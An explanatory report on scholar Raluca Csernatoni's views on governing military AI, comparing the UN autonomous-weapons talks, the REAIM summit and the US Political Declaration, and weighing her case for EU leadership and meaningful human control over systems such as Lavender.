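# Raluca Csernatoni on the International Governance of Military AI

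## Csernatoni and the international talks on military AI up to 2023

Raluca Csernatoni is an international relations scholar in Brussels who writes about European security and defence and the technologies that are changing both. One of her subjects is military AI, which covers any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. By the end of 2023, governments were discussing rules for it through United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a new series of summits that began in The Hague, and a declaration that the United States developed and invited other states to endorse. Csernatoni has compared these three efforts, and she wants the European Union to take the lead in building global rules.

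### Her work and who funds it

As of 2026, Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to Carnegie Europe's profile page, *Raluca Csernatoni*, she is also a professor of European security and defence at the Brussels School of Governance, part of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Her university research centre, the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS), lists her affiliation as Vesalius College, which is consistent because the Brussels School of Governance is an alliance between that college and the university's Institute for European Studies.

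Csernatoni's main text on the international talks is *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024), a Carnegie policy article. *Weaponizing Innovation?* (2023) surveys the EU's own military AI projects, and *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) covers the EU's turn towards deregulation. Her more recent views appear in two 2026 commentaries, *The Fog of AI War* and *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, and in a January 2026 podcast episode, *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, with Thomas de Waal of Carnegie Europe and Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University. She also publishes in academic journals such as *Geopolitics*, *European Security* and *Minds and Machines*, largely on European defence technology and the ideas behind it. She sets out her position on the diplomacy mostly in her think-tank pieces, which are short and written to persuade policymakers.

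Carnegie Europe thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, for supporting the 2024 article. According to Carnegie India, a McGovern grant also paid for a wider project that Csernatoni leads on the EU and the politics of AI. *The Fog of AI War* and the podcast came out of EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded cyber-diplomacy project on which Csernatoni is a team leader. Both carry a notice that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the EU's position. The June 2026 commentary has no funding notice. None of this shows that a funder shaped her conclusions, but she argues for a larger EU role in work that the EU partly funds.

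### What military AI covers

Csernatoni objects that the debate often treats the term "military AI" as meaning only killer robots. Most of what armies do with AI is more routine. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the American declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) count payroll, recruitment, promotions and the merging of intelligence data among the military uses of AI.

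Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, describes them as weapons that choose and strike targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". An example would be a drone that circles over an area, compares its camera footage with stored images of tanks, and dives on a match without anyone approving the strike. A drone that uses image recognition only to steer towards a tank picked by a soldier would not qualify, because a person has selected the target. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, calls LAWS a small but important subset of military AI.

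An AI decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Csernatoni's April 2026 commentary gives the example of Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. Lavender assigned probability scores to tens of thousands of Palestinian men based on surveillance data. Human analysts then reviewed its recommendations, spending an average of twenty seconds on each, according to reports she cites. Because a person formally made every decision, a treaty limited to LAWS would probably not cover Lavender, however thin the human review was. The distinction matters when comparing the three tracks because the UN talks concerned LAWS, while the summit and the American declaration also covered decision-support systems.

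Much of the argument about both kinds of system is about meaningful human control, the contested standard that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force. In 2024 Csernatoni saw growing agreement that such control matters but very little agreement on what it means in practice. In her 2026 commentary she was more concrete, writing that a person exercising meaningful judgement would review how the system identified the target, assess proportionality and decide whether to strike. Proportionality comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain.

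None of the three main texts that governments agreed on in 2023 contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The summit's participants referred to "human oversight", the United States and its partners to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and the UN General Assembly to "the role of humans in the use of force". Governments could accept this wording even if they disagreed about how much control a human must have.

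### The three tracks at the end of 2023

The UN track has two rows in the table below because states pursued it in two bodies with very different voting rules. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the other is the General Assembly. REAIM refers to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

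| Track | Convened by | Open to | Result by the end of 2023 | Binding? | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN: CCW and its GGE | CCW member states | States; others may observe | Guiding principles on LAWS | No | Consensus |
| UN: General Assembly | Standing UN body | All 193 UN members | Resolution 78/241 on LAWS | No | Majority vote |
| REAIM summit | The Netherlands, with South Korea | States, companies, researchers, civil society | Call to Action with 25 points | No | Each participant chooses whether to join |
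| Political Declaration | United States | States | Ten measures and six commitments | No | Each state chooses whether to endorse |

### The United Nations: consensus in Geneva, a vote in New York

The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states can add protocols on particular weapons, which bind the states that accept them. In 1995 they used a protocol to ban blinding lasers, a precedent that helps explain why diplomats raised autonomous weapons there. Informal talks began in Geneva in 2014, and the GGE first met in 2017. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups can attend and speak, but only member states decide. In 2019 those states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. In November 2023 they gave the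 group a new mandate to work out the elements of a possible instrument, while leaving open whether it would be a treaty.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that the other 127 support. To get any result, delegations have to cut a draft down to what the most reluctant state will accept or postpone the disputed part.

The General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining, with 26 not voting. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no. China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among those abstaining. The United States and all 27 EU members voted yes. The First Committee, where UN members debate disarmament, had earlier approved the draft by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, as CADE reported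 in *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. All four states that voted no in December belong to the CCW, where any one of them could have blocked the text.

The 152 states agreed to modest measures. In Resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), they affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. They asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry and to report back the following year. They did not open treaty negotiations, and they named the GGE, which decides by consensus, as the main place for further work. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Csernatoni notes that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had gone further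 by calling for a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban LAWS that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. The resolution acknowledges his efforts in general terms but sets no deadline.

### The Hague summit

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), some 2,000 delegates came from governments, businesses, universities, think tanks and civil society. Companies had a hall to show their products. At a GGE session, by contrast, government delegates discuss a possible legal instrument.

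The summit ended with a REAIM (2023) Call to Action, which any government, company or institution may join. Its supporters commit to ensuring that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use AI. They accept that military personnel should understand the limits of their systems, including biased data, and that human oversight is itself limited by people's time and capacity. They also admit that they cannot fully foresee what AI will do in the military domain. They recognise that defence ministries face a dilemma, because adopting AI too slowly may lead to a military disadvantage, while adopting it before adequate testing may cause inadvertent harm.

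The requests that follow are softly worded and set no deadlines or reporting duties. Supporters "invite" states to write national strategies, "encourage" them to share good practice and "call on" the private sector to promote responsible use, within the bounds of national security and commercial secrecy. The word "weapon" does not appear in the 25 points. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, recorded immediate complaints from human rights experts and academics that the statement was not legally binding and failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

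Sources differ on how many states signed the Call. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters reported more than 60. Both counts include China, whose signature made the Call unusually broad for a text on military technology. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission on AI to clarify what AI in the military domain means and set out conditions for governing it.

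### The Political Declaration

On the second day of the same summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks reproduce it with a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is favorable, but it is useful for understanding what the drafters meant.

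The ten measures are more specific than anything in the Call to Action. Endorsing states agree that they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, and that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences. States should also minimize unintended bias, give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Finally, they should train users to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. This last measure is directly relevant to decision-support systems like Lavender. In the Pentagon news report *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, Vergun (2023) expressly counts such systems as military AI.

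Much of the declaration repeats existing American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and they illustrate senior oversight with the reviews that a Pentagon directive already requires for autonomous weapons. They also acknowledge that the declaration creates no new legal obligations. States should make the methods and data behind their systems open to audit by their own defence personnel, but the drafters did not intend outsiders to have access. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, without setting a standard for what is appropriate. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether an endorsing state had changed its practice.

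Only states can endorse the declaration, and their number grew quickly after the United States began seeking endorsements. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. By the middle of the month, 45 states had joined the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and on 22 November Vergun gave the total as 47. It had reached 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, as Akin Gump reported in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

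China and Russia were not among them. China had signed the Call to Action in The Hague, where it recommended working through the UN, and then abstained in the General Assembly vote on the resolution. Russia did not sign the Call to Action and voted against the resolution. China, Russia and the United States are all members of the CCW. At the end of 2023 it was the only forum with a mandate to work on a possible legal instrument, and each of the three could veto the result.

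## Her 2024 analysis: weak initiatives and the obstacles to global rules

In her July 2024 paper *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni finds the three efforts of 2023 (REAIM, the American declaration and the UN resolution) too weak to produce global rules. She describes them as "nonbinding coalitions of the willing" around norms that are "watered-down or abstract". They differ mainly in membership, the technologies they cover and the kind of governance their members want. She calls the lack of anything stronger a "perilous regulatory void".

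The description fits REAIM and the American declaration, which states could choose to join. It fits the UN resolution less well, because the General Assembly adopted it by vote and the states that voted for it made no commitments about their own weapons. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, had reached the same conclusion five months earlier, in very similar words, but only about REAIM and the declaration. The two pieces are too similar to count as independent findings.

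The history of the American text is good evidence for the description "watered-down". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the February 2023 version, which had twelve sets of practices. One was that humans should keep control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed in November, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, has ten measures and no nuclear clause.

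### Existing law and non-binding norms

"Void" is the more doubtful word, because humanitarian law already applies to armies that use AI. The United States, Britain and Russia have argued that it is enough to regulate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, calls their view "largely correct". She argues that AI is a tool and that nothing about it changes a state's obligations.

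But Rosen also finds gaps in humanitarian law. The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a decision-support system that only recommends targets may escape that review. Humanitarian law also fits poorly with intelligence agencies whose work contributes to military operations, and with AI that states use outside armed conflict, where the stricter standards of human rights law apply. Csernatoni therefore overstates the legal void for drones that pick their own targets in a war. She is closer to the truth about software that recommends targets, such as Lavender, although humanitarian law still binds the officers who act on its recommendations.

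Rosen also defends non-binding texts. She thinks a treaty is unlikely because states won't ban applications that could be strategically useful, and that declarations and codes of conduct can meanwhile build agreement on norms. Javadi and Onderco believe that any later binding convention would need an inclusive forum like REAIM. But *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, who called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort.

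Both sides could be right about different states. The declaration gives governments with no policy on military AI a usable checklist, but it also gives those that want to avoid a treaty an alternative to point to. The host of the first REAIM summit did not present it as the first stage of a treaty either. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), told delegates that their work differed from traditional arms control and was much more about risk management.

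### Was the declaration top-down and REAIM bottom-up?

Csernatoni writes that the United States wanted the declaration to set out "from the top down" what counts as irresponsible behaviour, in response to perceived threats from China. She describes the REAIM summit, by contrast, as "bottom-up" and less politicised, and says it built knowledge among many kinds of participants.

The first half is partly right. The declaration did start in Washington, and *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the American security think tank CNAS, called it a "unilateral statement" that the United States should work on with its closest allies. But the declaration doesn't mention China. Javadi and Onderco infer that China was the target from the Biden administration's strategy papers, its restrictions on chip exports and its stated wish to define irresponsible state behaviour, and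 they say only that this "appears" to be the aim. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) does treat norms for military AI as part of a contest with China, but analysts wrote it two years later.

The second half is weaker, because governments convened REAIM too, and the forum was hardly above politics. The organisers did not invite Russia, and Iran complained that it had been excluded too. Austria and Brazil, which were among the leading supporters of a treaty and had proposed negotiations on LAWS in 2018, did not join the endorsing states.

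Javadi and Onderco think that the American launch at the summit caught the organisers off guard, and that the Call to Action leaves out the declaration to keep China's support. But Hoekstra thanked the United States from the stage for having "already responded to our call to action" and promised it full support. The note in the American Journal of International Law treats the summit and the declaration as a single "responsible AI" approach, which the United States and other military powers prefer to a treaty.

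The remaining contrast between the REAIM summit and the declaration is in membership, since REAIM was open to more than states and had China's signature. The two were much alike on whether states should accept binding limits.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

The first obstacle Csernatoni describes is competition between the two largest military powers, the United States and China. China's 2019 defence white paper promoted "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to modernising the army. The United States has tried to use controls to stop China from obtaining advanced chips. Csernatoni finds it unclear whether they serve American security, international peace or both.

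*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) explains more fully than the later July article how rivalry stops governments from agreeing on rules. Csernatoni argues that the belief among governments and companies that they are in a race matters more than who is ahead. That belief may lead them to cut corners on safety research and regulation, and the fear that China might catch up makes any rule that slows development look dangerous. She also argues that global rules would achieve little without China, but that including China would open disputes about democracy and human rights and change the agenda.

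This is plausible, but rivalry is only part of the explanation. The United States and Russia are adversaries, yet both held that existing law was enough. In the GGE in May 2023, according to the American Journal of International Law, a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument, while the United States and six partners proposed articles that mostly spelled out existing law. The group adopted neither and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions. A shared wish among military powers to keep their options open explains this better than hostility between them. It would also explain why neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome of the third REAIM summit, as RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reported in February 2026.

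### Why nuclear arms control is a poor model

Chip controls resemble efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several proposals for AI also draw on those efforts. OpenAI has called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear activities, and António Guterres supported the idea. Csernatoni sees some theoretical merit in a treaty that would stigmatise governments for seeking an advantage from dangerous military AI, but she doubts that the nuclear model would work.

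AI models are much easier to copy and pass on than warheads, which are physical objects and hard to make. Military AI is also harder to tell apart from civilian products than nuclear weapons are. The same image-recognition model might sort photographs for a newspaper and find vehicles for an artillery unit, so a rule against the military use would have to extend to civilian industry. Csernatoni adds that AI's risks, though possibly catastrophic, "remain speculative and hyped" next to the known devastation of the atomic bomb. That uncertainty makes it harder for rival powers to agree on restraint.

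Rosen strengthens the case by pointing out that AI is hard to inspect because it often leaves no physical trace on a weapon. A drone looks the same before and after an engineer loads new targeting software, and many systems can switch between modes with and without AI. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI had contributed to an unlawful strike, so cheating would be easier than under conventional arms control. However, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers relies on stigma and has no inspection system, and a rule on LAWS could work the same way.

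Csernatoni's remark about hype has dated. In her March 2024 paper, she described GPT-4 as possibly the most sophisticated language model yet. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so a judgement from 2024 is no guide to their dangers. Even then she took the dangers seriously. She warned in the same paper against racing ahead with a technology "still not fully understood or controlled", and suggested that a détente may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. If governments now find the dangers more concrete, they have a stronger reason to negotiate, but it will be just as hard as before to stop copying or to separate military from civilian uses.

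### Companies that set their own rules

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped the explicit bans on weapons development and military use from its usage guidelines, even as it called for more oversight of military AI. Csernatoni sees this as an example of "corporate nonstate sovereignty", her term for technology companies exercising powers that used to belong to states. Without global rules, the company could decide for itself what military work to permit. She also points to Ukraine, where the data company Palantir and the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI provided analytics for drone strikes and surveillance.

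Her March paper reports that industry produced thirty-two major machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three, which indicates the companies' large role in research. Csernatoni expects the sector to favour voluntary principles or light regulation and to resist laws that restrict or ban a technology.

She took the argument further in her essay for *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays in the journal *Minds and Machines*. She argues that traditional arms manufacturers mostly acted as proxies for their governments, whereas the technology giants have geopolitical influence of their own because they control data, computing power, talent and digital infrastructure. She leaves open whether these companies are a new kind of power or an extension of American power.

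Csernatoni's examples show that armies now depend on private suppliers, and that a supplier can quickly drop its promise not to do military work. But "sovereignty" is too strong a word for this. Palantir and Clearview AI were helping a government fight a war. OpenAI's ban on military work was voluntary, and a government could have written a binding one. The chip controls, which she discusses in the same article, show that Washington can bar companies from selling to certain customers.

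The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2024), in a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, looks at the investors behind these suppliers. Venture capitalists have put some $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021. Nearly nine in ten start-ups eventually fail, so investors need very high returns from the rest, and they push for faster contracts and more tolerance of risk. They also spend heavily on lobbying and hire former military and policy staff. Schwarz concedes that these start-ups still have a relatively small share of the defence market.

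Schwarz argues more broadly that features of current AI make responsible governance doubtful even where governments mean well. Drone systems reportedly need updates every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and AI systems probably need them more often. Each substantial update can break something and so needs testing, but armies at war have little time for that. She adds that AI systems work better with more data and more connections to other systems. Once an army has one, its officers look for other places to use it and no longer question whether to use it. She concludes that responsible military AI "will remain a chimera" unless states are willing to leave AI out where its risks exceed its benefits.

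The American declaration partly addresses this, since one of its measures calls for the monitoring of systems that update continuously. But armies might not keep that up during a war, and Schwarz's point about updates is the strongest part of her case. Her claim that AI has an inherent drive to expand is more philosophical and harder to test. She is also one of Csernatoni's co-authors on the 2025 collection, so the two are more allies than opponents. Still, Schwarz's argument challenges Csernatoni's hope that better norms can make military AI responsible.

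### A narrow UN debate and the dispute over human control

Another obstacle is the narrow scope of the UN talks. According to Csernatoni, states have discussed military AI there largely in terms of LAWS, which leaves out uses such as surveillance, cybersecurity and strategic decision-making. This is broadly accurate, although by 2023 the Security Council had held a meeting on AI and the Human Rights Council had asked for a study of new military technologies.

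It is less clear that a broader debate would help. Rosen wants governments to discuss specific uses of military AI rather than treat it as one thing, because a rule that suits one application may be useless for another. LAWS are a specific use, but states have not managed to define even those, and they would probably find it harder still to agree on rules for everything from logistics to targeting.

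Human control is also central to the talks, but Csernatoni argues that a person's control over each use of force becomes less meaningful as armies automate more of the steps that lead to an attack, because the systems are fast, complex and opaque. Ingvild Bode develops the point in an essay for Csernatoni and colleagues. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" is based on the assumption that only the person influences the machine, but in practice the machine also shapes what the person notices and decides. Someone meant to be accountable for a strike needs the authority to refuse it, enough information to judge it and time to think, and a rule that merely requires approval guarantees none of these.

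This makes the dispute about more than wording, because a state could assign a person to every decision and still leave the judgement to software. Bode doesn't conclude that autonomy and control are incompatible. People also exercise control when they design a system, test it and decide where to use it, and negotiators could write rules for those stages.

### The story of an inevitable race

Csernatoni thinks the way people talk about AI underlies several of these obstacles. Her March 2024 paper describes two kinds of story. In one, AI determines which states rise and fall, so a race for it is unavoidable. In the other, AI will transform everything, either for the better or to the point of human extinction. Both make the future look settled, and she asks who benefits from them.

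Csernatoni argues that these stories serve whoever gets to set the agenda, including the companies that build AI. A firm that can present its product as the key to national power or human survival attracts money and gains a say in policy. She cites a Carnegie colleague's warning that hype about superintelligence can distract policymakers from more pressing harms. The stories can also be self-fulfilling. If ministers believe a race is inevitable, they fund AI faster and treat caution as falling behind, and other countries take this as proof that the race is real. She thinks the EU is susceptible too, and quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, repeating a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

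According to Rosen, the strategist Kenneth Payne suggested that where AI shifts the balance of power, the most responsible course may be not to regulate its military use beyond what the law already requires. Anyone convinced that rivals will not hold back has a reason to refuse new limits.

Csernatoni's own essay in the 2025 collection she wrote with colleagues gives companies a larger role. Drawing on *Empire* (2000), in which the theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri argued that power no longer lies mainly with nation states, she describes a new "AI Empire" of technology giants and militaries. She is also more critical of the warnings, writing that fears of imminent superintelligence "lack robust scientific support" and help to legitimise corporate dominance. The collection appeared in August 2025 but came out of a seminar in May 2024, so this judgement also predates the systems of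 2026.

Asking who benefits from a claim is useful but cannot show that the claim is false, since a company may gain from warnings about its own technology and still be right about the danger. Csernatoni allowed for this in March 2024, writing that such stories shape policy "whether true or false". She also offered some evidence against the simplest version of the race story, noting that research collaborations between the United States and China quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. Her July article is less careful. It refers to a "gold rush", a "trillion-dollar arms race" and a future "Oppenheimer moment", and by the argument of her March paper, such language makes restraint harder to agree on.

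## Her case for European leadership, 2023 to 2026

Csernatoni thinks the European Union should break the deadlock by gathering a coalition behind common rules for military AI, and should hold its own defence industry to those rules. Since 2023 she has become more specific about what is going wrong on the battlefield, but she has said little about who in Europe would enforce the rules.

### Defence projects without a plan

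She began by criticising the EU. In *Weaponizing Innovation* she surveyed its defence-AI projects, from an early pilot scheme that included swarms of unmanned vehicles to the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. She warned that without a strategic vision these efforts risked becoming "scattered pieces of an absent overarching intellectual puzzle". She also doubted that enthusiasm for AI in defence was compatible with the trustworthy, human-centred AI the EU promotes elsewhere.

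The EU already had one relevant rule. The 2021 regulation behind the Defence Fund denies money to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over the choice of targets and the decision to attack "when carrying out strikes against humans". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note edited at the disarmament group Article 36, calls it the first binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. But it limits only what the fund pays for, so a member state could still develop such a weapon with its own money.

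### A coalition, risk tiers and a ban

In July 2024 Csernatoni proposed that the EU lead a coalition for the global governance of military AI, working through REAIM, the UN and partnerships with states and companies. The EU would also draw up a strategy to prohibit LAWS and a framework for military AI and dual-use AI, which has both military and civilian uses. It would base the framework on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which she thinks makes the EU "uniquely placed" to lead.

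The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. In Romansky's summary, it bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, must meet requirements on data quality, risk and human oversight. Chatbots need only a label, and spam filters are subject only to voluntary codes. Csernatoni doesn't say where military uses would go. Payroll software might belong in the lowest tier, a system like Lavender in the high-risk tier, and weapons that hunt people without human control in the banned one. The top tiers would cause the most trouble because, as Romansky observes, the systems that raise the gravest ethical concerns also have the greatest strategic value.

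The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. Csernatoni acknowledges this gap and treats it as a reason to write new rules. The exclusion has limits, since the Act does apply if, for example, a delivery company adopts navigation software that an army commissioned. Even so, the EU would be asking China and Russia to accept limits on their armed forces that its own members kept out of the AI Act.

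Csernatoni gives two reasons why national control alone is no longer enough. The effects of military AI cross borders, so states need to coordinate, and member states have already shown through schemes such as the Defence Fund that they can work together on difficult defence problems.

Neither reason fully justifies EU leadership. States could coordinate through NATO or the UN instead, and sharing the cost of research is much easier than sharing control over how armies fight. She concedes in the same article that security and defence are not EU competencies. Romansky adds that member states keep invoking Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them exempt themselves from EU directives on national-security grounds. Member states also disagree about what the policy should be. Austria has supported a total ban on LAWS, while France stresses the importance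 of AI for Europe's strategic autonomy. An EU strategy to prohibit LAWS would need the support of both.

### Alternatives from Helsinki and The Hague

*The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi et al., 2024), published five months before Csernatoni's article, examined whether the EU could lead such a coalition. The paper, written for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports a survey from late 2023, in which researchers approached 2,996 experts and received 479 responses. Of those who responded, 73% agreed that the EU was willing to build a coalition for regulating military AI, but only 51% agreed that it was able to. With a response rate of 16%, the survey is a rough guide to specialist opinion, and it does not measure what the EU can do.

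Creutz and colleagues would start with like-minded countries, and the experts named the United States most often as the EU's main partner. Csernatoni puts more weight on inclusive forums. By April 2026 she was writing of an "abdication of American leadership" on responsible military AI, so the Finnish institute's plan has held up less well than hers on this point. Creutz and colleagues did warn, however, that a second Trump presidency could drive the EU and the United States apart.

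They also argue that it makes little political or military sense for a state to limit its own military AI while its rivals do not, a problem that Csernatoni's 2024 article does not address. If the EU renounced LAWS and Russia kept them, European soldiers might suffer as a result. This is a serious objection to a one-sided ban on all such weapons. It is weaker against a ban on weapons that can't distinguish civilians from combatants, because humanitarian law already forbids European armies from using those, whatever the enemy does.

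Creutz and colleagues suggest extending the AI Act's risk framework to defence, much as Csernatoni later did. They say this might influence other countries, because American companies would have to comply or risk losing European business to competitors. This is the "Brussels effect", through which EU rules spread because firms want access to the European market. But it works only if European armies can buy elsewhere, and the authors accept that Europe would first have to catch up in military AI.

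Romansky, of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, has a more modest plan. She draws on the AI Act for confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, structured talks and information exchanges, which make states less likely to misread each other. For example, two governments might agree to warn each other at once if a software fault sends an armed drone across their border. Such measures can work without inspections, which are hard to carry out on software. Romansky would also like an international body to collect expertise and spread good practice, though she doubts it could punish anyone.

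Rivals could accept this more easily than a ban because they would give up very little. For the same reason, it would not stop an army from fielding a weapon that Csernatoni wants to prohibit. The two proposals are reasonably compatible, but they are not independent, since Romansky cites Csernatoni throughout. Romansky even presents her two arguments against purely national control as the thinking behind the AI Act, although Csernatoni had offered them as reasons to go beyond the Act.

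### Deregulation and dual-use AI

By May 2025 Csernatoni thought the EU was throwing away its main advantage. The European Commission had dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have eased victims' burden of proving how an AI system had harmed them. She saw this as part of a wider turn from regulation to competitiveness. She warned that deregulation could weaken Europe's bargaining power in global forums and leave technology companies and rival powers to set the agenda.

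This argument is weak when applied to military AI. A civilian liability law has little to do with whether Russia or the United States will accept limits on weapons, and she names no government that took the EU less seriously because of the change.

The paper later identifies a bigger threat to the EU's credibility. Member states led by France had pushed for the AI Act's national-security exemptions. Csernatoni understands why governments wanted them, but asks how the EU can champion human-centred AI abroad while its allies experiment with AI for military advantage and use surveillance tools with minimal oversight. European companies are part of the same trend. The German firm Helsing makes software that helps drones find targets in Ukraine, and has partnered with the French AI company Mistral to develop battlefield AI.

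She wants Europe to take part in this market. She writes that building a credible AI-equipped defence will be expensive and divisive, but that failing to build one would be worse. She proposes an EU-wide framework for dual-use AI, with risk tiers, licences and common criteria for deciding which systems have potential military uses. Member states would also align their export controls and their checks on who ends up using a product.

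This is the most practical of her proposals because the EU already has common rules on dual-use exports and would be extending a power it holds. A company selling an image-recognition model abroad might have to show that the buyer will not use it to pick targets. The framework would do much less about software that a European army develops for itself.

### Importing the habits of war

Many European officials want to learn from Ukraine, where engineers and volunteers reconfigure cheap systems weekly and sometimes daily. On the January 2026 podcast with de Waal and colleagues, Csernatoni said that Ukraine innovates this way because its survival is at stake. "But Europe is not at war," she added, warning that exceptional practices could become normal in Europe without legal and social safeguards. She accepted the need to rearm but wanted a public debate about it.

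Governments near Russia might reply that an army that waits for a war before learning to update its software quickly will learn too late. That is a fair point, but it supports practising fast updates more than skipping safeguards. In peacetime, armies can most easily test a system properly and have lawyers examine it.

Jessica Dorsey, the international lawyer on the same episode, said European governments should use that time to demand, as "clients" of American defence companies, proof that a system complies with their legal obligations before they buy it. Each defence ministry could do this through its own contracts, without waiting for the EU to gain new powers.

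### Human review in form and in substance

Csernatoni's April 2026 commentary, *The Fog of AI War*, is her most direct account of how AI affects decisions in combat. She begins with the benefits, noting that armies can send machines into the most dangerous areas ahead of soldiers and that AI can process sensor data faster than any person. She thinks a serious European policy has to accept that such systems save lives and that Europe's enemies will use them whatever Europe does.

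She takes an example from each of three wars. In Ukraine, developers retrained AI on classified battlefield data, which raised the rate at which drones engage targets. Israel's command systems assign each incoming Iranian missile to either American or Israeli air defences, to avoid wasting interceptors. The American LUCAS drone, which US forces first used in combat in February 2026, recognises objects by sight instead of relying on fixed satellite coordinates. Csernatoni writes that this makes it more precise, and less harmful to civilians, than the Iranian Shahed drone it was copied from. She gives no figures for these gains.

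She criticizes AI for replacing the old fog of war, in which commanders knew too little, with more scores and recommendations than anyone has time to evaluate. Her main example is Israel's Lavender system. According to the reports she cites, analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. A parallel system, Gospel, recommended buildings and other infrastructure as targets. By her account, it produced two hundred targets in less than two weeks, while officers working without it might have produced fifty in a year. That would be a roughly hundredfold increase in the rate. Both sets of figures are second-hand in her commentary, and the average doesn't show how long analysts spent on the hardest cases.

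She argues that human oversight in such a system is often "procedurally present but substantively empty". Someone approves each strike but has too little time to contest the machine's recommendation.

By this report's own calculation, not Csernatoni's, one analyst spending 20 seconds on each target could review 1,000 recommendations in about 5.6 hours. At an assumed 20 minutes each, the same list would take about 333 hours, so an army would need about 42 analysts to finish it in one eight-hour shift. Careful review therefore need not slow a whole campaign, but it requires many more trained people, and they would need more information than the score.

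Csernatoni adds that AI spreads decisions among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears". This overstates the law. Dorsey said on the podcast that a commander who chooses to deploy a technology is responsible for its effects. In practice, it may still be very hard to show who made the mistake, and then nobody may be held accountable.

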